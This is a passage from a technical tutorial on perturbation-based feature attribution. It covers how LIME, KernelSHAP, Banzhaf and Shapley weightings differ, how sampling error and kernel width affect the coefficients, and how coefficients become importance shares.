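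gSMILE and RoPE-LIME compute a mask's weight from the wording of the masked prompt, so a mask that removes a word with a lot of meaning gets less weight than one that removes a filler word. The meaningful word is therefore present in most of the heavily weighted masks, much as if it had a higher probability of being kept. If the two words matter only as a pair, the filler word tends to get the larger coefficient.

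### The Shapley kernel

KernelSHAP weights a mask with s kept features by

$$k(s)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)} .$$

With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a mask that keeps either one feature or nine. A mask that keeps five gets a weight of 0.0014, 70 times smaller. Because nearly empty inputs get the same weight as nearly full ones, KernelSHAP does not concentrate on inputs close to the original, and in that sense it is not a local method.

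The formula divides by zero when s = 0 or s = d, which gives KernelSHAP its two infinite weights. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, note that software can replace these with a large constant such as 1,000,000 and scale the other weights to add up to 1. They describe sampling the remaining masks in two stages. The first stage picks the number of kept features, with probability proportional to 1/(s(d − s)), and the second picks that many features at random.

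The kernel gives each mask size from 1 to d − 1 equal weight when the fit compares two features. To distinguish the coefficients of features i and j, the regression needs masks that keep one and remove the other. Among the masks that keep s features, a fraction s(d − s)/(d(d − 1)) keeps i and removes j. Multiplying this fraction by the number of masks that keep s features and by k(s) gives 1/d for every s.

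The Shapley value balances the sizes in the same way. Lin and colleagues write it as

$$\phi_i=\frac1d\sum_{S\not\ni i}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big],$$

which averages the feature's effect over the subsets of each size and then averages over the sizes. Subtracting φ_j from φ_i leaves the same equal-weight average over sizes as the regression, so the fitted coefficients of any two features differ by exactly as much as their Shapley values. KernelSHAP's constraint makes the coefficients add up to the difference between the full and the empty response, as Shapley values do. With the same differences and the same total, the coefficients have to be the Shapley values.

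Without the constraint, this can fail badly. For example, if the response is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, the six masks between empty and full all have a response of 0, so a regression on those six alone gives every feature a coefficient of 0. With the constraint, the coefficients must add up to 1, so by symmetry each feature gets 1/3.

In terms of the polynomial, the Shapley value divides each interaction term equally among its members:

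$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{a(T)}{|T|}.$$

This follows from adding the features one at a time in a random order. The term a(T) enters the response when the last member of T is added, and each member is equally likely to be last. In the search engine example, the first name and the surname each get half of their interaction term, so the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the same as the Banzhaf values. KernelSHAP's intercept, however, is 0, the true response to the empty input, while the equal-weight fit's is −0.25. The constraint also raises the total squared error over the eight masks to 1.0, twice that of the equal-weight fit.

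Short descriptions of the Shapley value often fit the Banzhaf value just as well. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a software package for Shapley values, describes the Shapley value as a feature's contribution averaged over all combinations of known and unknown values for the other features. The paper's formula is correct, but this description omits the weight given to each combination. The Banzhaf value weights every combination equally, so the middle sizes get the most total weight because they contain the most combinations. With 100 other features, about 96% of its weight falls on combinations with 40 to 60 known features. The Shapley value puts only 21% there, and gives the one combination with no known features as much weight as all the combinations with 50 known features together.

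### Averaging over p

The p-formula leads to the Shapley value by a second route. Suppose the analyst has no reason to prefer one value of p, computes the coefficients for every p between 0 and 1, and averages them. The average of p^(|T|−1) over that range is

$$\int_0^1 p^{|T|-1}\,dp=\frac1{|T|},$$

so each a(T) ends up divided by |T|, exactly as in the Shapley value. In the search engine example, each name's coefficient is p, which averages to 0.5.

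Marichal and Mathonet interpret this as uncertainty about how likely the features are to be present. If all features share one unknown probability, averaging over it gives the Shapley value, and every number of present features, from none to all, is equally likely. If each feature has its own unknown probability, the other members of T contribute a factor of 1/2 each, and the average is the Banzhaf value. Each feature is then present or absent with equal probability, independently of the others, so usually about half are present.

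Averaging the coefficients is different from pooling the masks and fitting one regression. Pooled masks have correlated digits because a coin with a high p keeps most features and a coin with a low p removes most of them. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021), LIME's text version comes close to the pooled fit. For each mask, it first draws the number of words to remove, with every number from 1 to d equally likely, and then chooses the words at random. This is nearly the same as picking p at random for each mask.

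Mardaoui and Garreau give formulas for a model that returns 1 only if all m words in a set are present. For a long text and a very wide kernel, each of these words gets a coefficient of about 6/((m + 1)(m + 2)). This is 1 for one word and 0.5 for two, matching both the Banzhaf and Shapley values. For three words it is 0.3, which lies between the Banzhaf value of 0.25 and the Shapley value of 0.33.

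### LIME's kernel

LIME's image and text versions measure how far a mask is from the full mask by the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two strings of digits. For a mask with s kept features, this works out to 1 − √(s/d), and the weight is

$$\pi(s)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{s/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where ν is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. The weight depends only on how many features the mask removes. In a text, a mask that removes only "not" has the same weight as one that removes only "the".

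This kernel doesn't have the form p^s(1 − p)^(d−s), so the p-formula doesn't apply exactly. Garreau and Mardaoui solved the regression for the image version, where a fair coin decides about each patch:

$$\beta_j=\frac1c\Big(\sigma_1E[\pi f]+\sigma_2E[\pi z_jf]+\sigma_3\sum_{k\neq j}E[\pi z_kf]\Big).$$

Each E is an average over fair-coin masks. The constants depend only on the number of features and the kernel width, through the average weight α₀ = E[π] and the similar averages α₁ = E[πz₁] and α₂ = E[πz₁z₂]. With D short for α₁² − α₀α₂, they simplify to

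$$c=\alpha_1(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)-(d-1)D,\qquad \sigma_1=-\alpha_1,\qquad \sigma_2=\frac{c+D}{\alpha_1-\alpha_2},\qquad \sigma_3=\frac{D}{\alpha_1-\alpha_2}.$$

The term with σ₃ corrects for the correlation that the kernel creates between the digits of a mask. It vanishes when D is zero, as it is for weights of the form p^s(1 − p)^(d−s).

As the kernel gets very wide, every weight approaches 1, and the constants approach c = 1/4, σ₁ = −1/2, σ₂ = 1 and σ₃ = 0. The coefficient then approaches 4E[z_j f] − 2E[f], which equals the difference in means from the worked example and is therefore the Banzhaf value. Lin and colleagues reach the same limit more briefly by noting that, with equal weights, the problem is the one Hammer and Holzman solved.

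Lin and colleagues also argue that a very narrow kernel gives the leave-one-out effect. They offer numerical evidence instead of a proof, but a short argument confirms it. A surrogate that matches the full input and has the leave-one-out effects as its slopes fits the full mask and all d masks with one removed feature exactly, so all its errors are on masks that remove two or more. As the kernel narrows, the weight of those masks becomes negligible compared with the weight of the masks that remove one. The best surrogate can't have a larger weighted error than this one, so its own errors on the masks with one removed feature must shrink to zero and its slopes approach the leave-one-out effects.

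Sampling masks by flipping a fair coin for each patch can't reach this limit in practice. Among 1,000 such masks of an image with 100 patches, the one that removes the fewest patches typically removes about 34. A narrow kernel then puts nearly all the weight on a few masks, which makes the scores unstable.

The width can even change a coefficient's sign. Mardaoui and Garreau plot LIME's coefficient for the word "came" in one text, and it is negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. An interaction between two words is enough to cause this. Suppose a word adds 0.3 to the response by itself, but its effect is 0.5 lower when a second word is present. By the p-formula, its coefficient is 0.3 − 0.5p, which is 0.05 at p = 0.5 and about −0.2 when p is near 1. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

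### The default width and the number of features

At a fixed width, the meaning of LIME's coefficients also depends on the number of features. In the search engine example, the closed form gives each name a coefficient of 0.77 at the default width, close to the p-formula at p = 0.8. Adding features that have no effect on the response lowers each name's coefficient to 0.58 with ten features in total and to 0.51 with 100. The city's share rises from 21% to 26% and then to 28%, although the model uses the three original features exactly as before.

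This happens because the masks that remove about half the features come to dominate the fit. At the default width, the full mask has only twice the weight of a mask that removes half the features. With 100 features, nearly all fair-coin masks keep between 40 and 60, and their weights range only from 0.34 to 0.67. LIME uses the kernel to make explanations local, but with many features the default setting for images does little more than estimate Banzhaf values.

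Lin and colleagues report a similar result. They computed the matrix that turns all 2^d responses into LIME coefficients and compared it with the corresponding matrix for Banzhaf values. For 10 to 25 features, the difference was close to zero at every default width. However, they measured the difference as the square root of the summed squared differences between entries, and the entries of the Banzhaf matrix are tiny. With 20 features, the whole Banzhaf matrix has a size of only 0.009 by this measure, so a small absolute difference could still be a large relative one. The drop from 0.77 to 0.51 in the search engine example is better evidence that LIME approaches the Banzhaf value as the number of features grows.

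Some definitions of the width leave out a factor of two, which causes a further problem. Lin and colleagues divide the squared distance by σ² alone, so the image default of ν = 0.25 should become σ² = 2ν² = 0.125, but they list σ² = 0.25. With their value, a mask that removes half the features gets a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.50.

The gap is larger for text. Mardaoui and Garreau report that LIME's code multiplies text distances by 100, so its default width of 25 corresponds to ν = 0.25, the same as for images. Lin and colleagues enter 25 as σ² without rescaling the distance. A mask that removes half the words then has a weight of 0.997, so the kernel is nearly flat. Unless the code changed between the two papers, their text setting is 200 times too large. Comparing the weights that kernels give to a mask that removes half the features is safer than comparing their nominal widths.

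### When the weights make no difference

If a response has no interaction terms, it is linear in the mask digits, and one linear surrogate reproduces it exactly on every mask. That surrogate is therefore the best fit under any weights, provided the masks with positive weight are varied enough to determine the coefficients. The Banzhaf value, the Shapley value and the leave-one-out effect are then all equal to a({i}). An analyst can therefore test for interactions by refitting the recorded responses with a different kernel, without running the model again. If the coefficients change by more than sampling error can explain, the features interact.

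If the interactions involve at most two features at a time, the Banzhaf and Shapley values still agree, because 1/2^(|T|−1) and 1/|T| are both 1/2 for a pair. Both equal

$$a(\{i\})+\tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}a(\{i,j\}).$$

The leave-one-out effect counts each pairwise interaction in full instead of halving it, so it generally differs from the Banzhaf and Shapley values. Those two values can differ from each other only when three or more features interact jointly.

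Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion (also called leave-one-out) all fit a linear function to the same model by minimizing squared error, but over different distributions of masks. They also prove that if an explanation is accurate over one distribution, there is another distribution on which its worst error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the nearest linear function.

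In the search engine example, every linear surrogate is off by at least 0.25 on some mask. The equal-weight surrogate achieves this minimum, with an error of exactly 0.25 on every mask. The leave-one-out surrogate, −1 + z₁ + z₂ + 0.4z₃, is exact on six of the eight masks but off by 1 on the two that remove both names.

Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without first saying which inputs it should cover. Their theorem doesn't show that the distributions people use in practice lead to very different scores, since the proof constructs the second distribution around an input where the explanation fails. Their advice to choose the inputs first is still sound, because the coefficient measures something different for each choice.

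### Which question each weighting answers

Mardaoui and Garreau test LIME on a simple rule applied to a restaurant review of 35 distinct words. The rule returns 1 if the word "food" is present, or if "about" and "everything" are both present, and 0 otherwise. All three words are in the review. As a polynomial, the response is z₁ + z₂z₃ − z₁z₂z₃, with "food" as feature 1. The formulas above give the following coefficients, and the other 32 words get zero:

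| Quantity | Question | "food" | "about" | "everything" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | What changes if only this word goes from the review? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p-formula, p = 0.8 | What does the word add on average when each other word is present 80% of the time? | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Banzhaf value | What does it add on average over all subsets of the other words? | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
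| Shapley value | How much of the total change from no words to all words belongs to this word? | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Effect alone (p near 0) | What does the word do with no other words around? | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is correct. The leave-one-out effects are zero because the review satisfies the rule in two ways. Without "food", the other two words still trigger the rule, and without either of those, "food" still does. Someone who wants to know whether a single deletion would change the output needs the leave-one-out row, but it would mislead someone looking for the words that the rule depends on. Its importance shares are also undefined because the coefficients add up to zero.

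The Shapley values are the natural choice for dividing up a total because they always add up to the difference between the full and the empty response, which is 1 here. The Banzhaf values add up to 1.25. The sum no longer matters once the analyst converts the coefficients into importance shares, which add up to 100% for any weighting. "Food" then gets 60% by the Banzhaf values and 67% by the Shapley values.

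The choice of weights also affects how errors in the responses carry over to the scores. Lin and colleagues compare all the ways of averaging a feature's effects that treat features with the same role alike. They measure sensitivity by the largest change in the scores that a given total change in the 2^d responses can cause. The Banzhaf value is the least sensitive and the leave-one-out effect is the most, with bounds of 0.002 and 4.6 for 20 features. The bounds differ so much because each Banzhaf value averages over all 1,048,576 responses, while each leave-one-out effect is the difference between two.

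## Sampling error and the number of masks

The formulas in the last section describe fits to all 2^d masks. In practice, the analyst fits a random sample of masks, and a second run with a different random seed gives somewhat different coefficients. In the search engine example, 100 fair-coin masks might keep the surname 55 times. The first name then gets a coefficient of about 0.55 instead of 0.5, because it adds 1 to the response only when the surname is present. If the next run keeps the surname 47 times, the coefficient will be about 0.47.

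### The standard error of a coefficient

The typical size of this error follows from a short calculation. Take the linear surrogate that fits all 2^d masks best, and write e(z) for the response minus its prediction. Let σ be the spread of the responses around this surrogate, meaning the root mean square of e over all masks. For n fair-coin masks with equal weights, the error of a slope is approximately

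$$\hat\beta_i-\beta_i\approx\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}2\,(2z_{ki}-1)\,e(z_k).$$

1. A regression recovers the linear part of the response exactly, so only e can cause an error.
2. The digits of fair-coin masks are uncorrelated, so each slope is close to the covariance between its digit and the response, divided by the variance of the digit. That variance is 1/4. The contribution of e is the average of (z_i − ½)e divided by 1/4, which is the expression above.
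3. The factor 2(2z_i − 1) is either 2 or −2, so the square of each term is 4e², with a mean of 4σ². The terms have a mean of zero because e is uncorrelated with every digit. An average of n independent terms of this kind has variance 4σ²/n.

The standard error is the square root of that variance:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\beta_i)\approx\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for any weights and any way of drawing masks. The leading term of the squared error is the variance of the weighted residual divided by the number of masks. The approximation underestimates the error when n is not much larger than d, and replacing n with n − d − 1 roughly corrects this. An analyst can estimate σ from the fit by dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − d − 1 and taking the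 square root.

In the search engine example, the surrogate is off by 0.25 on every mask, so σ = 0.25 and the standard error at n = 100 is 0.05. The true coefficient is 0.5 for the first name and 0.4 for the city. Their errors are uncorrelated, so the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.07, and the city ranks above the first name in about 8% of runs with 100 masks. With 200 masks, the gap of 0.1 between the true coefficients equals two standard errors of the difference.

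If the model is deterministic, the same mask always gives the same response, so all of σ comes from interactions between features, not from measurement noise as in most uses of regression. Without interactions, the regression recovers the coefficients exactly from any set of masks varied enough to determine them. A single pairwise interaction of size a gives σ = |a|/4, and with several pairs, the squared contributions sum to σ². Twenty features with an interaction of 0.1 between every pair have 190 such terms, so σ is about 0.34, and the standard error is still 0.02 with 1,000 masks.

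### When the model's output is itself random

Language models usually generate text by random sampling, so the same masked prompt can produce different answers. Let τ be the standard deviation of the response over repeated runs on one mask. The standard error becomes 2√((σ² + τ²)/n), which is no longer zero for a model without interactions. Suppose the response is 1 if the model repeats its original yes-or-no answer and 0 otherwise. When the two answers are equally likely, τ is 0.5. With σ = 0.25 and 100 masks, the standard error rises from 0.05 to 0.11. Scoring a fixed answer by its probability, as ContextCite does, avoids this noise.

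For a fixed number of runs, using a new mask each time reduces sampling error more than running each mask several times and averaging. With N runs in total and r runs per mask, the squared standard error is 4(rσ² + τ²)/N, which is smallest at r = 1. Covert and Lee found the same pattern in a related problem, where each response is an average over a whole dataset. Pairing each mask with one randomly chosen data row worked well, while computing the full average for every mask was too slow to reach convergence. Their method makes an exception for the full and empty masks. Any noise in those two responses directly affects the sum of KernelSHAP's coefficients, so it is worth running these masks many times.

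### Effective sample size under unequal weights

If a few masks have most of the weight, the others hardly affect the fit. The effective sample size measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_k w_k\big)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}.$$

A weighted average of independent values with equal variance is as precise as a plain average of n_eff of them. Replacing n with n_eff in the standard error formula gives a reasonable approximation if the residuals are about the same size on heavily and lightly weighted masks.

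With equal weights, n_eff equals n. At its default width, LIME's image kernel reduces the effective sample size of 1,000 fair-coin masks only slightly, to about 830 for an image with ten patches and about 970 for one with 100. A much narrower kernel can make the effective sample size too small for the fit. If each additional patch removed divides the weight by nine million, then among 1,000 masks of a 100-patch image, the one or two that remove the fewest patches have practically all the weight. The effective sample size is then one or two, but the fit has 101 coefficients.

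### A bound that asks for more masks than exist

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's coefficients for images settle down as the number of masks grows. If the response never exceeds M in absolute value, the whole set of coefficients is within ε of its limit, with probability at least 1 − η, once n is larger than a constant times

$$\max(M,M^2)\,\varepsilon^{-2}\,d^{\,7}\,e^{4/\nu^2}\log\frac{8d}{\eta},$$

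where ν is the kernel width. The factor ε⁻² agrees with the standard error formula, since halving the error takes four times as many masks. The other factors make the bound useless for choosing n. For 100 patches, the default width of 0.25, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, it comes to about 6 × 10⁴⁴ masks before the constant. An image with 100 patches has only about 10³⁰ different masks.

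The standard error formula gives a far smaller number of masks. For responses between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5. In that worst case, the squared errors of 100 coefficients add up to about 100/n, so reaching a total error (the square root of that sum) of 0.1 takes about 10,000 masks. Garreau and Mardaoui call the control "quite poor" for many patches or a narrow kernel, but the theorem is still useful because it proves that a limit exists. In their test on a handwritten digit, five runs with 1,000 masks each gave coefficients scattered closely around the predicted limit.

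### Whether the default ridge penalty matters

Garreau and Mardaoui judge LIME's default ridge penalty small enough to ignore, but Tan, Tian and Li (2023) argue in *GLIME* that it causes LIME's instability. They say the penalty dominates the fit because the weights are so small.

Both are right about the settings they use, which differ in the distance that goes into the kernel. Garreau and Mardaoui keep the default cosine distance, which gives a mask that removes half the patches a weight of 0.50. Tan and colleagues use Euclidean distance, which they say the original LIME paper recommends for images. A mask that removes r patches then has a weight of exp(−r/ν²). At a width of ν = 0.25, each removed patch divides the weight by e¹⁶, which is the factor of nine million above. For an image with 20 patches, they calculate that a half-removed mask weighs about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about two in 100,000 fair-coin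 masks for an image of this size remove fewer than two patches.

Which case applies depends on the total weight of the masks. When the digits are balanced and the intercept is unpenalized, ridge multiplies each slope by V/(V + λ), where V is a quarter of the total weight. With 1,000 masks that weigh about 0.5 each, V is about 125, and λ = 1 shrinks the slopes by less than 1%. With the Euclidean weights, V is practically zero, so ridge shrinks the slopes to practically zero.

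Shrinking every coefficient by the same factor would not change the importance shares, but a dominant penalty stops the regression from correcting each slope for the other features. Each slope becomes proportional to the covariance between its own digit and the response, so the other features' effects add to the noise. With 100 equally weighted masks in the search engine example, this would raise the first name's standard error from 0.05 to about 0.08, after rescaling the coefficient to its usual size. The tiny effective sample size adds far more noise than this.

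Tan and colleagues measured the instability on 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds each. They compared the 20 highest-scoring patches from different seeds by the Jaccard index, which is the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. At width 0.25, LIME scored about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 masks, so two lists of 20 shared only about 11 patches. The surrogate's R-squared was close to zero, as expected if all its slopes are close to zero. Removing the weights made LIME much more stable, and removing only the penalty helped a little. At widths of 1 and 5, neither change mattered much. At width 5, this is because a typical mask of 40 patches weighs about 0.45. At width 1, the formula still gives such a mask a weight of about two in a billion, so the penalty ought to dominate there too, and the result needs another explanation.

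Their remedy, GLIME-Binomial, builds the kernel into the random draw. It keeps each feature with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/ν²)) and gives every mask the same full weight. As with KernelSHAP's way of drawing masks, the coefficients converge to those of the weighted version as the number of masks grows, provided the penalty is adjusted to match.

The reported gains at the narrowest width deserve some doubt, though. GLIME-Binomial reaches a Jaccard index of 0.998 at width 0.25 with 1,024 masks, compared with 0.77 at width 0.5 and 0.66 at width 5. At width 0.25, the formula removes each patch with a probability of about one in nine million. The expected total is about 0.01 removals across 1,024 masks of a 100-patch image, so almost every run would use only the original image and return zero for every patch. Runs full of ties can agree perfectly without containing any information. Unless the code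 differs from the formula, the result at width 0.5, where the formula removes about 2% of the patches, is more meaningful.

### Trading stability against fit

Visani, Bagli and Chesani studied how the kernel width affects the fit and stability of LIME in *OptiLIME* (2020). They worked with tables of continuous values, where LIME draws new data points around the original one. A narrow kernel concentrates on a small region in which a curved function looks almost straight, so R-squared is high. However, the inputs vary little within that region, which makes the slope hard to estimate. On a toy dataset with one feature, R-squared fell steadily as the width grew, while an index of agreement between repeated runs rose.

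The same trade-off appears with masks when the analyst keeps each feature with probability p. In the search engine example, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the linear surrogate's R-squared from 0.73 to 0.90, but it also increases the first name's standard error with 100 masks from 0.05 to 0.07.

In OptiLIME, the user sets a target R-squared and the method searches for the widest kernel that reaches it, since the widest one is also the most stable. Visani and colleagues used a target of 0.9 for a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 clinical measurements, and the search chose different widths for the two patients they show. The drawback is that the two patients' coefficients mean slightly different things, because a coefficient's meaning depends on the kernel, as the last section showed. The method suits an analyst who wants a good local fit and has no particular question in mind.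 Banzhaf and Shapley values each require specific weights, so an analyst who wants them can reduce the error only by using more masks or choosing them better.

Visani and colleagues also advise against the ridge penalty. They argue that ridge helps when data are noisy, but that a model's responses lie exactly on the surface LIME tries to approximate. This is true, but interactions have much the same effect as noise when there are few masks, so a penalty can still reduce the error from a small sample, though it adds some bias.

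Zhao and colleagues took a Bayesian approach in BayLIME, a 2021 variant of LIME. The analyst states a prior guess μ₀ for the coefficients, with a precision λ that expresses how firmly to hold it, and the fit combines the guess with the data:

$$\hat\beta=(\lambda I+\alpha Z'WZ)^{-1}(\lambda\mu_0+\alpha Z'Wy).$$

Here α is the precision of the responses, the inverse of their noise variance. With μ₀ = 0, this is ridge regression with a penalty of λ/α. The prior could also come from another explanation method or from earlier explanations of similar inputs. Suppose the prior guess for the first name is 0.7 and has the same weight as the data. The average result moves from 0.5 to 0.6, and the spread between runs halves from 0.05 to 0.025. The spread shrinks because every run uses the same guess, but the average is now less accurate, so a small spread is not evidence that the prior was right.

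### How fast KernelSHAP converges

The standard error of KernelSHAP is harder to derive because the sum of its coefficients is constrained. Covert and Lee studied it by comparing two estimators. The original KernelSHAP estimates both the matrix A and the vector b in its solution from the sampled masks. The second estimator calculates A exactly, since A depends only on how the masks are drawn, and estimates only b. Covert and Lee prove that the second is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs equals the Shapley values. For the original, they could prove only that it converges as the sample grows.

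The original version is nevertheless much better. In 250 runs on one prediction from a census income dataset, nearly all the error of both estimators was variance. The original's bias was negligible and its variance far lower. They then counted how many masks each estimator needed to reach the same accuracy on 100 predictions from each of four datasets. The table gives these numbers relative to the best method:

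| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired masks | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Original, paired masks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The theory of Liu and colleagues explains the large gap between the original and the unbiased version. If a feature happens to appear too often in the sample, both A and b reflect the excess. In the original version these two errors largely cancel, so only the residuals around the linear surrogate cause error. They don't cancel in the unbiased version, so its error depends on the variation of the entire response. For a response without interactions, the original is exact, while the unbiased version still varies from run to run.

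With pairing, each time the analyst draws a mask, they also add its complement, which keeps exactly the features that the mask removes. This made the original KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average, counting both masks of each pair as model runs. Every feature then appears in exactly half of the masks. In the search engine example, the first name's coefficient depended on how often the sample kept the surname, and pairing fixes that share at one half. The error disappears for all three features because the only interaction involves two features (the section on adding interaction terms gives the general reason). Covert and Lee prove that pairing never increases the variance of any entry of b for the unbiased estimator. A guarantee for the full set of Shapley values needs a further condition on the response. The evidence for the original estimator is experimental.

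They also measured the rate of convergence. The original estimator's variance multiplied by the number of masks stayed constant as the sample grew, so the error falls in proportion to 1/√n, as in the equal-weight case. This makes it possible to compute standard errors with little computation. While collecting n masks, the analyst also fits separate batches of m masks each, calculates the variance of the estimates between batches, and multiplies it by m/n to get the variance for n masks.

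Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below a fraction t, for instance 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest coefficients. Because the standard errors shrink at a known rate, an early estimate of them also predicts how many masks this will take. In their tests, the predictions were somewhat too high at first and improved with more masks. The rule requires many masks when all the features have similar scores. With fair-coin masks and the search engine's coefficients, where the gap is only 0.1, a 1% threshold would require 250,000 draws, although 200 are enough to separate the city from the first name by two standard errors.

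### Reweighting repeated masks and choosing better ones

KernelSHAP draws masks with replacement, so it can draw the same mask several times. The standard procedure runs the model once for each different mask and uses the number of draws as the weight. Olsen and Jullum point out that these counts are random and add variance for no benefit. They replace each count with its expected value, given that the mask came up at least once. For a mask with probability p and L draws, the weight is proportional to

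$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^L}.$$

With ten features and 100 draws, a mask that keeps one feature has a probability of 0.0196. If it is drawn at all, its expected count is 2.3, whether it came up once or five times. A mask that keeps five features has a probability of 0.00028 and an expected count of 1.01. The kernel weights of these two masks differ by a factor of 70, but using them in the regression would be a mistake because the draw already favours masks with large weights, and that preference would be counted twice.

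In Olsen and Jullum's experiments, the new weights combined with pairing needed 5% to 50% fewer model runs than the widely used SHAP package for Python to reach the same accuracy. The package removes some randomness by including all masks of the most heavily weighted sizes when the budget allows. For ten features and 100 masks, it includes all 20 masks that keep one or nine features and samples the other 80. Olsen and Jullum found that version 0.46.0 pairs every mask with its complement except those that keep exactly half of the features, but they could not tell whether this was deliberate.

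Liu and colleagues choose masks according to where the surrogate fits badly. Their method, EASE, uses 20% of the masks as a pilot sample, fits a simple surrogate to them, and finds the mask sizes with the largest weighted residuals. It then draws the remaining masks mostly from those sizes. The final estimate is the surrogate's Shapley values plus a correction computed from the residuals. EASE fits the surrogate and computes the correction on different masks so that the same errors don't enter both.

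With a budget of 200 model runs per feature, a version of EASE with a simple surrogate had the lowest error on all six real problems tested, four of which concerned image patches or table columns. The gains were small on three of the tabular problems, where a nearly linear surrogate already explained most of the response and left little residual error to reduce. In artificial games, EASE did best for Shapley values but not always for Banzhaf values. EASE is also a method for large budgets, since 200 runs per feature means 5,000 runs for a prompt of 25 sentences. Pairing the masks takes almost no effort and is the better first step.

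### Deciding when to stop

An analyst can put standard errors on any of these fits without knowing σ in advance:

1. If there are ten features or fewer, run all the masks (at most 1,024) when the budget allows. A deterministic model then has no sampling error.
2. Otherwise, start with several times d + 1 masks, in complement pairs if the kernel gives a mask and its complement the same weight.
3. Bootstrap the fit. Draw n rows at random with replacement from the recorded masks and responses, refit, and repeat about 1,000 times. For paired masks, draw whole pairs. This requires no further model runs, and it also captures the noise of sampled outputs.
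4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of each coefficient's values. The same refits give intervals for the importance shares, though noise inflates the absolute value of a coefficient near zero, as the next section explains.
5. To compare two features, take their difference within each refit, because their errors may be correlated.
6. Stop when the ranking that matters, such as the top three features, is the same in at least 95% of the refits. If it isn't, add masks. The number needed to put a gap of two standard errors between two features is about n(2s/g)², where g is their current gap and s is its standard error.

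In the search engine example with 100 masks, g is about 0.1 and s is 0.07, which gives the 200 masks found earlier. However, adding masks will never settle the order of the first name and the surname, because their true coefficients are equal. It helps to choose beforehand the largest difference that doesn't matter, and to report two features as tied once the interval for their difference lies between minus and plus that value.

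Checking after every batch makes the analyst more likely to stop on a lucky sample, so a second run with a new seed is a useful final test. When masks are scarce, separate runs are safer than the bootstrap, because a resample contains only about 63% of the original masks. In ContextCite's example with 32 masks for 98 sentences, a resample would contain only about 20 distinct masks. Neither approach detects bias that is the same in every run, such as shrinkage from a lasso or ridge penalty. Refitting the recorded responses with a smaller penalty is a useful check for that bias.

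## Turning coefficients into shares of importance

The fit leaves the analyst with one signed coefficient per feature. The last two steps of the procedure turn these into importance shares:

$$s_i=\frac{|\hat\beta_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{d}|\hat\beta_j|}.$$

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) gives this formula for attribution scores of any kind and calls the result a "fractional contribution". In *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2024), Dineen, Kridel and colleagues apply the same formula to SHAP values.

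Dividing by the sum only makes sense if the coefficients are on the same scale. *SurvLIMEpy* (2023), which describes a version of LIME for survival models, fits its surrogate to the feature values themselves, so a coefficient for age would be an effect per year. It compares absolute coefficients directly only when the features are standardised, and otherwise multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value first. This problem doesn't arise with masks, because every variable in the regression is either 0 or 1 and each coefficient is already the effect of a whole feature.

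### What the division keeps and what it discards

The shares preserve the order of the absolute coefficients and the ratios between them. They don't depend on the units of the response, so recording a probability as a percentage multiplies every coefficient by 100 but leaves the shares the same. Adding a constant to the response changes only the intercept. Switching from probabilities to log-odds can change the shares, because the transformation is nonlinear.

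Taking absolute values removes the sign. According to *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023), a positive score means the feature raises the output for this input, and a negative score means it lowers it. If two sentences each have a 40% share, a reader can't tell whether they move the output in the same direction or in opposite directions.

The division then removes the size of the total effect. Importance shares add up to 100% whether removing all the features changes a probability by 0.9 or by 0.0009. Signed scores retain that size if they satisfy completeness, which means that they add up to the total change in the output from a baseline, as Shapley values do. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider completeness too restrictive as a general requirement.

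The shares also don't reflect how well the surrogate fits. The response 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.4z₃ has no interactions, so a linear surrogate reproduces it exactly. The search engine's response, z₁z₂ + 0.4z₃, has the same equal-weight coefficients and therefore the same shares (36%, 36% and 29%), but its linear surrogate has an R-squared of only 0.73.

### How published studies use absolute scores

Some studies skip the division. Nayyem, Rakin and Wang (2024), in *Bridging Interpretability and Robustness Using LIME-Guided Model Refinement*, fit LIME's weighted regression to image classifiers and use |β_j| as the importance of feature j. They flag features whose importance exceeds a threshold and retrain the model to rely less on them. Raw coefficients suit this purpose better than shares, because a feature can have a 30% share on an image where no feature has much effect. Nayyem and colleagues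 want to find features that are irrelevant to the task, such as background artefacts, but the rule in their algorithm doesn't check relevance, so it would also flag relevant features, such as the cat in a picture of a cat.

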